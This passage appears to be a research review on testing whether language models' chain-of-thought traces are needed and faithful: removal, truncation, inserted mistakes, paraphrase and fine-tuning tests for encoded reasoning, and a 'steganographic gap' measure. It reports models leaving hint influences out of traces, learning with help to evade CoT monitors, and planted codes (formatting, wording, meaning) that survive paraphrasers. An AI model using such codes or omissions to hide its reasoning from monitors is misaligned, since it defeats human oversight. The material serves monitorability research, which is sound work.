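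The DeepSeek model is the exception. It was trained on the outputs of a larger model that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and it followed few errors on any benchmark, even BBH, where its ordinary accuracy was only 20.2%. Jia and Mu attribute this to the model checking its own work. If they are right, low propagation in a reasoning model doesn't mean that the model ignores its trace, since it has to read a mistake to correct it.

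We can't tell from their data how often that happened. A language model sorted the surviving answers into silent bypass and self-correction, but the share it labelled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its prompt. The error propagation labels are more reliable because they depend mainly on whether the final answer was wrong. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed with each other on that point every time, and with the original labels 96.2% of the time. They did find that the original labels overcounted propagation on BBH. In a random subsample, the original labels put it at 44%, but the two people put it at 24%. That is still higher than their figures for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%), but the differences between benchmarks are smaller than in the first table.

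### When the behaviour itself needs the trace

A model can need its trace to reach the answer and still leave out what a monitor is looking for, as Bürger and colleagues' medical cases showed. A tester who wants to know whether traces would expose some form of misbehaviour should therefore choose questions that make the misbehaviour hard to carry out without written reasoning.

In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish "CoT-as-rationalization", where the text justifies something the model could have done anyway, from "CoT-as-computation", where the model needs the text to do it. They reran earlier experiments in which models had hidden what influenced them, but made the bad behaviour difficult enough that the models had to work it out in writing, where a monitor could see it.

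The researchers also tried to get models to evade the monitor. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated optimization against the monitor. This supports the idea that traces are more informative when the model needs them, at least for 2025 models. It also means that experiments with easy and hard hints can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

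### Question sets go out of date

Mathematics problems that take a strong student 15 minutes would have been good candidates for the removal test on earlier models, which reached only the 6-minute level without written working in the AISI tests reported by 凤凰网. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 minutes, so it can probably solve many of these problems silently. Its traces would then look post-hoc, and a tester who reused the set might think that the new model had stopped reasoning in writing.

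Other evidence supports this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than the AISI team had expected.

The trend seems to come from ordinary progress, since silent reasoning improves as models get better at predicting text. Pachocki and colleagues found that some architecture changes also improve it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a forum post by draganover (2026), gathers more evidence for the link with text prediction, measured by perplexity (lower is better). It also mentions a press report that Astra is a "looped" transformer, which runs its internal state through the same layers more than once. The theorems of He and colleagues still apply if the number of loops is fixed, but each loop adds depth, so questions have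 to be longer before one pass fails. draganover wants every leading lab to publish how perplexity relates to the difficulty of the problems its models can solve silently, which would help testers decide where to start looking for questions.

For now, the tester has to apply the selection rule again for each model, which is much easier with tasks of adjustable length. With A₅, the tester can add rearrangements until accuracy without a trace drops below 20%, then check that accuracy with a trace is still above 90%. Using new random lists also rules out remembered answers. If accuracy with a trace falls below 90% before accuracy without one falls below 20%, no length will work and the tester has to choose a different task for that model.

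Questions that need longer reasoning can also make it harder for models to leave things out. When the institute asked models to omit particular things from their written reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones, but according to 凤凰网, they still struggled to do so consistently when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

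## Remove or cut short the reasoning to test reliance

Once the tester has suitable questions, the removal test has three steps:

1. Let the model answer each question normally several times, and record every trace and answer.
2. Remove each trace, or part of it, and make the model answer at once.
3. Count how often the model repeats the answer it gave with that trace, or read off that answer's probability, as Liu and colleagues do for their necessity score.

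The tester also needs to know how often two ordinary runs give the same answer. If they agree only 80% of the time, then 78% agreement after removing the reasoning is no sign of reliance.

### Ways to remove a trace

Testers remove the reasoning in several ways, which differ in what they leave unchanged and how much access to the model they need.

| Variant | What stays the same | Access needed |
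|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to answer without reasoning, or switch its thinking mode off | The question | An ordinary prompt or setting |
| Fill in an empty thinking section and let the model go on | The question and the usual layout | Prefilling (writing the start of the model's output) |
| Put a single "..." where the trace was and ask for the answer | The question, the layout and the request for an answer | Replacing the trace |
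| Cut the trace at successive points and ask for the answer each time | Everything before the cut | A readable trace and prefilling |
| Insert a mistake, delete what follows and let the model go on | Everything before the mistake, and the chance to reason further | A readable trace and prefilling |

The first variant is the least reliable because the model may reason anyway, but it is often the only one available for closed models. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Thinking Inertia* and could prefill answers only for the Qwen and DeepSeek models, not for GPT-5.4 or Gemini-3-Flash.

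Cutting the trace at successive points also shows where the answer becomes fixed. Inserting a mistake tests whether the model follows a wrong step, which it can do even in a trace it didn't need.

### The original experiments

Lanham and colleagues introduced these tests in 2023, using an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters that had been through the usual training to be a helpful assistant. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 traces per question. The traces were short by today's standards, with an average of four sentences. The researchers intervened in four ways:

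- **Early answering.** They cut each trace after every sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all, and asked for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes.** A second model rewrote one sentence with an error in it, and the first model continued from there. In one example, the error turned 24% of TV owners into 20%. The model went on to calculate 6% instead of 7.2%, and as 6% wasn't among the options, it chose 4.67%.
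- **Paraphrasing.** A model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy stayed close to normal on almost every task.
- **Filler tokens.** They replaced the trace with strings of "..." of increasing length, up to that of the longest trace for the question. Accuracy didn't rise on any task, and it fell slightly on two.

The researchers used the first two tests to look for post-hoc reasoning. For each, they plotted how often the model kept its original answer against how much of the trace came before the cut or the mistake, and measured the area over this curve. An area of 0 means the answer never changed, and a larger area means the model relied more on its reasoning.

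| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Area, early answering | Area, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
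| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed more than 60% of the model's answers on AQuA and less than 10% on each of the three school-science tasks. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by one point, because it corrected only slightly more answers than it made wrong. Accuracy alone would therefore understate how much the model relied on the trace. Adding a mistake to the trace had a larger effect than cutting it on all eight tasks, as one would expect if models sometimes follow text they don't need.

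Lanham and colleagues also measured how often models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters gave the same answer with and without a trace. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did. When adding 2 to 16 numbers, larger models relied on the trace less, and all models relied on it less for easier sums. The researchers concluded that a less capable model may be the better choice where faithful reasoning matters.

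They had no independent knowledge of how the model reached its answers, so they couldn't check their tests against it.

### Does the test just measure accuracy?

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, objected to the comparison between model sizes. It treats the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without its trace as a measure of unfaithfulness:

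unfaithfulness = (questions with the same answer both ways) / (all questions)

They repeated the experiment on three families of open models. In the Llama 2 family, the score rose with size, as it had for the larger Anthropic models. In the Pythia family, it fell and then rose, but the turning point came at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion.

The smallest Pythia models scored high on unfaithfulness because they couldn't do the tasks and tended to pick the same letter whatever the question, so their answers matched with and without a trace. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a trace, shuffled the options the second time, and counted how often the model picked the same letter. They then divided the unfaithfulness score by that rate. Accuracy explained 2.5% of the variation in the scores before the correction and 74% after it, and they concluded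 that the measure was too crude to capture faithfulness.

The correction probably produced some of that correlation. Suppose a model always answers four-option questions correctly. When the options are shuffled, it will pick the same letter only about a quarter of the time, because the right answer has usually moved. If its answers with and without a trace agree 95% of the time, its corrected score is 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8. A model that always picks A has its score divided by 1, which leaves it unchanged. The correction can therefore make accurate models look up to four times as unfaithful.

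The objection still holds without the correction. A model that gets 95% of questions right with a trace and 95% without one must give the same answer on at least 90% of them. This overlap reflects how easy the questions are for the model, and doesn't make its explanations less honest than a weaker model's. Questions that are too hard can produce the opposite error, because a model that guesses among five options may guess differently after any change to the text and so appear to rely on its trace.

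So the same-answer rate shows whether a particular model needed its trace for a particular problem, but it can't rank models by faithfulness. Applying the selection rule removes both distortions, because accuracy with the trace is then high and the same-answer rate is low.

### The remaining text may give the answer away

If the model gives the same answer after the tester cuts the trace, it may have read that answer in the remaining text. Lanham and colleagues noticed that their model almost always stated its answer in the last few sentences, so they paraphrased only the beginning of each trace and had the model write the rest again.

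Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much a stated answer can distort such tests. Garcia took worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and ended each with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia then gave them to Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, with errors in one third of each solution at a time. Accuracy was 97% with intact solutions, 98% with errors in the first third, 97% with errors in the middle and 21% with errors in the last third. Most of this drop depended on the answer line. When Garcia removed it, errors in the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

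Garcia then varied the reasoning and the answer line separately. The model's accuracy was as follows:

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Right reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Larger models were harder to mislead. After correct reasoning, Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer line every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 30% of the time and Qwen 2.5-32B 1% of the time. Truncation can still give misleading results for large models, because a model that rejects a wrong answer line can still copy a right one. Qwen3-32B apparently did this when He and colleagues cut its traces.

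The remedy is to cut the trace before it first states the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) finds that point on AIME problems by searching for the correct number standing on its own. Where an answer can take several forms, a second language model looks for its first complete statement. A removal test should search for the answer the tested model gave, even if it was wrong.

A trace can also nearly reach the answer without stating it. If the tester cuts the trace for 17 × 24 just after "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 68", the model only has to add two numbers. If it answers 408, it didn't need the rest of the trace, but it may well have needed the part before the cut. Only removing the whole trace tests whether the model needed it at all.

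*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found this pattern in reasoning models on AIME 2025. For each trace, the researchers located a point at which the text so far was enough to reproduce the final answer. When they corrupted 20% of the numbers before that point, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they corrupted the same share after it. After that point, the model often appeared to question or recheck its answer, but cutting those passages made almost no difference. In such a trace, the answer depends on the reasoning up to that point, and the rest is post-hoc. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) similarly tracks a model's answer through its trace, counting how often the answer switches and how many tokens come after the last switch.

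Garcia recommends three checks before drawing conclusions from altered traces: measuring accuracy from the question alone, noting where the format states the answer, and trying alterations at every position instead of just one.

### The model may reason in its reply

A reasoning model usually writes its trace in a separate thinking section before replying to the user. Emptying the thinking section doesn't stop the model from reasoning in its reply.

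Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, filled the thinking section with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, then wrote a step-by-step solution in its reply. It used 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens than usual and, given enough attempts per problem, solved about as many. This is good evidence that the long thinking section was often unnecessary, but not that the model could do without written reasoning, because the reply contained some. On the theorem-proving and coding tasks, the required answer was a long text in which the model could work things out.

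Lei and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave six models yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and had another language model judge whether each reply contained a reasoning step. They first switched thinking off, then also told the models to answer "directly without any reasoning". For four of the models, they also tried prefilling the reply with "The answer is" and an opening bracket, so that the model's answer should come next.

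| | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with reasoning, thinking off | 5.2% | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Replies with reasoning, also told not to reason | 0.1% | 5.4% | 62.0% |
| Accuracy, thinking off | 83.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy, answer prefilled | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |

The open-ended questions came from GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy was 84% with thinking switched off, but 33% when the models had to start with the answer. Some models still reasoned inside the answer bracket or corrected themselves afterwards, so Lei and colleagues scored only the first answer. A tester who had just switched thinking off would have judged most of the traces post-hoc.

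Whether a model answers without showing its working depends on the form of the question as well as its difficulty. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave a bare answer to 62.5% of the yes/no versions of a set of numerical questions, 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions of the same questions and none of the open-ended ones. This is a problem for testers because open-ended questions protect best against lucky guesses. Where prefilling isn't possible, a tester can ask for a bare number and set aside replies that contain working. The remaining replies may come mostly from questions the model found easy, so the tester should also report how many replies they set aside.

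Further training can bring back reasoning in a mode that is supposed to have none. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, studied three models that can answer with or without thinking, after developers' usual training methods had improved their accuracy with thinking off. The models' replies then contained more of the phrases typical of their thinking mode. The researchers found a direction in the models' internal activations that separated the two modes, and training had shifted the activations along it. Reversing that shift removed between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gain in nine trained versions that had improved. A higher score with thinking off therefore doesn't always mean that a model has become better at silent reasoning.

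### The format may cause the errors

Prefilling an answer prevents visible reasoning, but the unfamiliar format can itself lower accuracy. On yes/no questions, Lei and colleagues found that telling models not to reason removed almost all visible reasoning without changing accuracy, while prefilling the answer lowered accuracy by about nine points. The format probably caused that drop, since there was hardly any reasoning left for prefilling to remove. On open-ended questions, prefilling lowered accuracy by 51 points, and some of that drop may also come from the format rather than from reliance on reasoning.

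In extreme cases, a model does worse with part of its reasoning than with none. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) studied models that follow a fixed series of steps to answer from retrieved documents, some of them wrong. Cutting the trace after the second step lowered accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%. Models that answered from memory, with no documents or steps, averaged 44.7%. The paper's explanation is that the cut stopped the model partway through a structured format, before the part where it gives its answer. Wrong documents may also have misled the model, which couldn't happen in the memory-only runs. Either way, the 45-point drop overstates how much the model relied on the missing steps.

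Even one unsuitable sentence can do this. Some of Garcia's experiments replaced the answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then got the sign wrong in 94 of 100 answers, and its accuracy was 6%, compared with 27% when the replacement sentence was more neutral.

A tester can check for such effects by applying the same removal to questions the model can answer without a trace. Any errors on those must come from the format. It also helps to compare two variants, such as an empty thinking section and a single "...", both followed by the same prefilled answer. If their results differ greatly, at least one measures something besides reliance. Including a few examples of direct answers in the prompt makes the format more familiar to the model.

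### The model may correct an inserted mistake

Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's trace and took a changed answer as evidence that the model was using the trace. An unchanged answer doesn't show that a reasoning model ignored its trace, because the model may have corrected the mistake, as Jia and Mu suspected their DeepSeek model of doing.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the traces of nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 competition problems that all nine could solve. They inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text, among other things, at five points in each trace, and let the models continue. In most cases, the models recovered almost every time. One problem involved putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number, and the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying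 such numbers by 9. The model replied, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to what the problem said.

Testers can look for signs of correction in the trace. About 15% of sentences in the unaltered traces expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply for a few sentences after most kinds of alteration. Recovering from a wrong step also made the traces of eight of the nine models 9% to 32% longer, and those of the ninth nearly five times as long. Doubt alone doesn't prove that the model detected an error, though. When the researchers inserted a correct step written by another model, the tested model also wrote "Wait" before confirming that the step was right.

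When a model keeps its answer, it is hard to tell why without reading the continuations. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, inserting a mistake reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy by 64%, while three Claude models ranged from a 7% loss to a 3% gain. The Claude models may have ignored their traces or corrected them, and the accuracy figures fit both explanations. Demanding an answer immediately after the mistake prevents visible correction, but it brings back the format problem.

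### A trace can be necessary and still leave something out

A trace that the model needs can still omit an influence on the answer, as in Bürger and colleagues' medical cases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* studied such cases by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to an option the model hadn't chosen, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it, naming it in the prompt's metadata, or marking it with black squares. In at least 80% of the cases where three small models switched to the hinted option, their traces didn't mention the hint.

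Replacing those traces with a single "..." often changed the answer. It did so in more than 20% of cases in many settings, in up to 60% for one model with the black squares, and in up to 72% with two larger models. The models were therefore relying on the traces, even though the traces left out the hint. That omission would lead many researchers to call them unfaithful, and some to assume they were post-hoc.

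To find out how the hint reached the answer, the researchers combined questions and traces from different runs. Let Q be the question, Qₕ the question with the hint, C the trace written without the hint, and Cₕ the trace written with it. They measured the probability of the hinted answer, H, and calculated two effects:

direct effect = P(H | Qₕ, C) − P(H | Q, C)

effect through the trace = P(H | Q, Cₕ) − P(H | Q, C)

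In the second line, the model gets a question without the hint, plus a trace that the hint influenced but that never mentions it. If the hinted answer becomes more likely, the trace must have carried the influence. This happened with the professor hint for all three small models on all three question sets. The black squares influenced answers mostly through the trace, while the metadata hint, which gives the answer outright, influenced them mostly directly.

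Garcia's results suggest that copying may explain part of this effect. If Cₕ ends by stating the hinted answer, the model may simply copy it, and the rest of the trace may matter little. Repeating the measurement with traces cut before they state an answer would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. The language model that checked the traces for mentions of the hint was also often wrong, but the researchers' conclusions didn't change when they repeated the "..." test on traces that contained none of the hint's words.

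A single trace is also weak evidence of what a model would mention in others. When the researchers sampled 16 traces per question with the professor hint, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. Extra samples made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints. A tester who wants to know whether traces reveal a particular influence therefore has to vary that influence and read several traces, even when the removal test clearly shows that the model needs its traces.

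## Paraphrase the reasoning to look for a code

When a model depends on its trace, the paraphrase test can show whether it depends on the exact wording. The tester can either give the paraphrase to the model that wrote the original or train a fresh copy of that model on it.

### Have the same model work from the paraphrase

1. Let the model write traces for questions that pass the selection rule.
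2. Cut each trace before it first states the answer.
3. Have a second model reword the rest. It should see neither the question nor the answer, because otherwise it may solve the problem itself and write the solution into the paraphrase.
4. Put the paraphrase where the original was, and have the first model either answer at once or carry on reasoning.
5. Do the same with the original text, cut at the same point, and compare how often the model gives its usual answer.

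Lanham and colleagues let their model carry on reasoning, and its accuracy hardly changed.

If the model answers immediately after reading the paraphrased trace, the test can find only codes that the answer directly depends on. A model might use a code earlier in its reasoning. For example, it could use a numbered list to record that a quantity is even or a bulleted list to record that it is odd, look back at the list twenty lines later, and then write its conclusion in plain words. Paraphrasing the finished trace would not change the answer, because the plain words already contain everything the answer needs. To catch such a code, the tester has to reword each paragraph as the model writes it, so that the model reads only paraphrases of its earlier text.

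Constant rewording can also disrupt a model that uses no code. When researchers at Anthropic tried this in 2025, just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on the MATH competition problems by 7%, before any paraphrasing. The model may also pick up the paraphraser's style, so that later paraphrases reword text that already imitates a paraphrase. A tester who uses this version therefore needs a control run with the same interruptions but no rewording. Fine-tuning the model on traces in which some blocks are already paraphrased might also help, by making the interruptions familiar.

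### Train a fresh copy on the paraphrases

In the second procedure, a newly trained model writes its own trace from beginning to end without interruption. This requires the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning taught it to reason at length. For closed models, only the developer has the base model.

1. Collect traces that led the reasoning model to right answers.
2. Have another model paraphrase them.
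3. Fine-tune one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.
4. Give both copies new questions and compare their accuracy.

If the reasoning model relied on a code and the paraphraser removed it, the second copy never sees the code and should do worse.

In 2025, the Anthropic researchers ran this test on 10,000 mathematical traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (a version saved partway through training). Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases. The two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH, so the researchers concluded that encoded reasoning did not play a significant role in these traces.

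One of them also estimated how much a hidden code could have contributed. If the paraphraser destroyed at least a fifth of any code, the code's full contribution would be at most five times the difference in accuracy between the two copies, or about 7 percentage points. That implies a difference of about 1.4 points, which is close to the sampling error of about 1 point on each score. Written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The researcher said that a 5-point difference on some future model would be very concerning. By the same calculation, a code could then account for up to 25 points.

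This estimate assumes that a code becomes less useful in proportion to how much of it the paraphraser destroys. A code that repeated its information in several places could lose a fifth of its signs and still work perfectly, in which case the two copies would score the same.

Equal scores also don't rule out that the reasoning model used a code during its own training. A code might have helped it discover good strategies, which the new copy could then learn from the plain-language paraphrases and use to do well without the code.

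### What a paraphraser has to change

To remove the code in the list example, a paraphraser has to write numbered and bulleted lists the same way or choose between the two formats at random. If it always swapped one format for the other, the lists would still differ, and a model trained on the paraphrases could learn the code in its new form. Anthropic's researchers did some of both by telling the paraphraser to follow standard forms and sampling its output with some randomness.

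Paraphrasing reasoning into standard forms can change its meaning. In one trace, the model correctly found that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then wrote "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase began "This is wrong", which turned a doubt into a false statement. A copy of the model trained on the paraphrases then wrote "This is wrong" repeatedly in its own solutions. Overall accuracy on MATH barely fell, but the habit might reduce accuracy more on harder problems.

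The researchers tried several variations:

- **Smaller base models.** These scored much lower than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, but it made little difference whether they learned from originals or paraphrases.
- **Paraphrasing in chunks.** Accuracy was slightly lower when the paraphraser handled each trace in several pieces, with somewhat different instructions. The style was less consistent, and the researchers had not removed paraphrases that were over 25% longer or shorter than the originals, as they had in the main experiment. It is therefore hard to say what caused the drop.
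- **Deleting words at random.** Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, by similar amounts for originals and paraphrases. A fragile code in the originals should have made them suffer more, but the researchers considered this evidence ambiguous because base models struggle to learn from damaged text.

Copies of the model trained to leave the trace empty or fill it by counting to 3,000 did badly, so the model needed its reasoning on these questions. If it hadn't, the similar scores would have been little evidence about whether the reasoning contained a code.

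### Later Claude models

Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Opus 4.6 and described it in the model's system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks. The researchers used 11,000 mathematical traces from reinforcement learning and a paraphraser based on Claude Sonnet 4. They rewrote the paraphraser's instructions because the earlier version too often copied large chunks of text. The two copies again performed very similarly, this time on AIME 2025 with 16 attempts per question. Anthropic concluded that most of the information the model uses in its mathematical traces is probably understandable to people.

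Anthropic used the same paraphraser for Claude Mythos Preview, with 9,000 traces and an internal mathematics benchmark, and again found similar performance. According to the card, the model probably doesn't use a code, but it still may not always write down what a monitor would need to know.

Both tests used checkpoints from before training ended, because repeating them on the final model would have been expensive. Anthropic argues that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually and that most of the reinforcement learning was already complete. That is plausible, but tests on an earlier checkpoint can't detect changes that happened afterward. For Opus 4.6, a technical error let the content of traces affect the reward in under 0.01% of training episodes, and these episodes came disproportionately from late in training.

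The choice of task is a bigger limitation. All three tests used mathematics, and the two later ones excluded traces in which the model used tools. A model has no obvious reason to hide anything while solving an equation, so a code would develop there only if it helped the model get the right answer. A model working as an agent might have other reasons to use a code if someone monitors its plans.

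The next two system cards for this line of models seem to have moved to other measures. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June, has no section on ruling out encoded content, but it lists tests of how well the model controls what appears in its trace and how well monitors can use the trace. The card's summary describes the reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than in earlier models, with more jargon. Dense text is probably also harder to paraphrase without losing something. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, dated September, lists a section on control of the trace but again none on encoded content. According to its summary, the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling its trace, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

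### Either result can mislead

Anwar and colleagues argue that either result of the fine-tuning test is hard to interpret. If the two copies score the same, there may have been no code, the code may have survived the paraphrase and reached both copies, or a few thousand examples may have been too few for either copy to learn it. If the copy trained on paraphrases scores lower, the paraphraser may have broken a code, dropped a reasoning step, or written text that was harder to learn from.

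Most of these problems also affect the first procedure.

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models find it harder to learn to reason covertly in innocent-looking text than to hide a message in it. If performance drops after paraphrasing, this is one reason, for now, to check whether the paraphrase lost content before concluding that the trace contains a code.

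### Six codes and two paraphrasers

To see how often paraphrasing fails, Anwar and colleagues tested it on codes they had planted, including the one in the loan summaries described earlier. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write the summaries and, as a separate task, to make loan decisions from them. In the training data, the applicant's nationality determined every decision, and each summary contained a code for that nationality. A model that ignored the code and judged only the finances could be right about 70% of the time.

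There were six codes: two structural (formatting), two syntactic (wording) and two semantic (meaning). The researchers trained a version of the model on each code and then gave it 1,000 new summaries, first as written and then after paraphrasing. They adapted the light paraphraser's instructions from those in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet experiment. They told the aggressive one to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while keeping the meaning. The accuracy of the decisions was as follows:

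| Code | Group | Original | Light paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | Formatting | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | Formatting | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | Wording | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95% |
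| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | Meaning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The light paraphraser removed only the code that used active and passive sentences. It left even the capital letters in headings unchanged. The aggressive paraphraser damaged all four formatting and wording codes but had almost no effect on the two codes that used meaning, which even a perfect paraphrase would preserve.

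The 38% accuracy is odd, because guessing would give about 50%. A model that does worse than chance is still getting information from the text, since reversing its decisions would make it right 62% of the time. The aggressive paraphraser probably swapped "employment" and "job" often enough to reverse part of the code. A fresh model trained on those paraphrases might learn the reversed version, as in the swapped-lists example.

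The aggressive paraphraser also lost more of the content. A language model compared 600 originals with their paraphrases and judged that the light paraphraser had preserved the content in 97% of cases and the aggressive one in 84%. For the "employment" and "job" summaries, the aggressive paraphraser's rate was only 76%. It changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000" and "12 years" to "a decade and a half". In one case, it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses of the same amount, making them twelve times as high. These percentages are only estimates, since the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases and may have missed its own kinds of mistake.

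To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers gave 2,000 summaries without any code to a model that had never seen a code. After aggressive paraphrasing, its overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%. But its accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applications that should be accepted and fell from 67% to 59% on those that should be rejected. Vague wording had removed some of the warning signs, such as high expenses. A tester should therefore check accuracy separately for each kind of answer, because the overall figure can hide a large drop in one of them.

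Anwar and colleagues note several limits of their experiment. They planted each code with explicit examples, whereas a code that emerged during reinforcement learning might be messier and easier to break. They tested each code alone, although a real model could combine several. Loan summaries also offer many ways to hide a signal in the meaning, probably more than mathematical traces do. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but gives little evidence of how often it would fail on codes that models develop on their own.

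It also tested only the paraphrasing step. The researchers infer that a fresh copy of the model would pick up a code that survives paraphrasing, but they did not train copies to check. They also did not test Anthropic's newer paraphraser, which copies less of the original text, so their figures don't show what that paraphraser missed in Opus 4.6.

### Compare what two models learn from the trace

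A tester can also look for a code without trying to destroy it, by giving the original trace to another model of similar ability and checking whether it helps that model as much as it helps the tested one. The other model should benefit if the trace states its reasoning plainly, but it won't if the useful part is in a code it doesn't know.

Anwar and colleagues call the difference the steganographic gap. They first define how much usable information a trace contains for a given model:

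I = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X)

Here X is the question, Z is the trace and Y is the right answer. U is the best average score that the model can reach with what it has been given. If the score is accuracy, I is the number of percentage points that the trace adds. The gap is the difference between the two models:

Δ = I(tested) − I(comparison)

Dividing by the tested model's benefit gives a normalized gap:

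Δ̃ = Δ / I(tested) = 1 − I(comparison) / I(tested)

Suppose the tested model answers questions like 17 × 24 correctly 5% of the time without a trace and 95% of the time with one, a benefit of 90 points. If the trace is "17 × 20 = 340, and 17 × 4 = 68", the comparison model should also improve from about 5% to 95%, so the gap between the two benefits is zero. If the trace is "Two such quantities should multiply", with the numbers hidden in the word lengths, the comparison model stays at 5%. Its benefit is zero, so the gap is 90 points and the normalized gap is 1. If it partly deciphers the code and reaches 50%, its benefit is 45 points and the normalized gap is 0.5.

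The normalized gap is divided by how much the trace helps the tested model, so it means little unless that benefit is substantial. This is another reason to choose questions that need written reasoning.

In the loan experiment, the accuracy gap revealed all six codes, including the two based on meaning. The comparison model, which had learned to make decisions from ordinary summaries, was 27 to 52 points less accurate than the models that could decode them.

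The gap first measured for at least one code was too large because it partly reflected the comparison model's unfamiliarity with the style of the text. On summaries with coded headings, the model's accuracy was only 48%, far below the roughly 70% that the finances allowed. It had trained on short lists, but these summaries were long and full of hedged language. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, and the gap fell from 52 to 35 points.

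The gap can also show whether a paraphraser removed a code. Losing content should hurt both models, while losing the code should hurt only the model that can decode it. Aggressive paraphrasing removed most of the code in the headings, where the gap fell from 52 to 13 points, but not the code in the favourable and unfavourable readings, where it went from 28 to 30.

### The gap depends on the comparison model and the task

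A gap shows that the tested model can use something in the trace that the comparison model can't. The trace may contain a code, or the comparison model may be less capable and might fail to follow even a plainly written proof. The test can also miss a code, because a weak model often has more to gain from a good trace, which shrinks the gap. When Anwar and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter one on mostly readable traces, the smaller model sometimes benefited more, which made the gap negative.

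The result also depends on what the comparison model already knows. In one experiment, models used code words to keep track of a coin. The normalized gap was 0.92 with a comparison model that knew none of the code words, but 0.29 with one that knew half of them. In a separate test, the gap shrank as the researchers gave the comparison model more time to think, because the model then worked out the code words more often.

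A newer model isn't always a better comparison. Models based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than models based on GPT-5 when they tried to recover a secret from traces that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 had written in cipher. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may partly understand each other's codes, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards interfered. A tester should therefore use several comparison models and take a gap more seriously if it persists with the most capable ones.

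If every capable model can read a code, there is no gap. In another version of the loan task, a model learned through reinforcement learning to write negatively about applicants of one nationality and positively about those of the other. An untrained model's decisions from these summaries were just as accurate, at about 88%. By this definition the summaries were not steganographic, even though their tone carried information that they did not state. A person might still miss that information. If the concern is whether people can understand a trace, the comparison should use people, or a model that understands about as much as they do.

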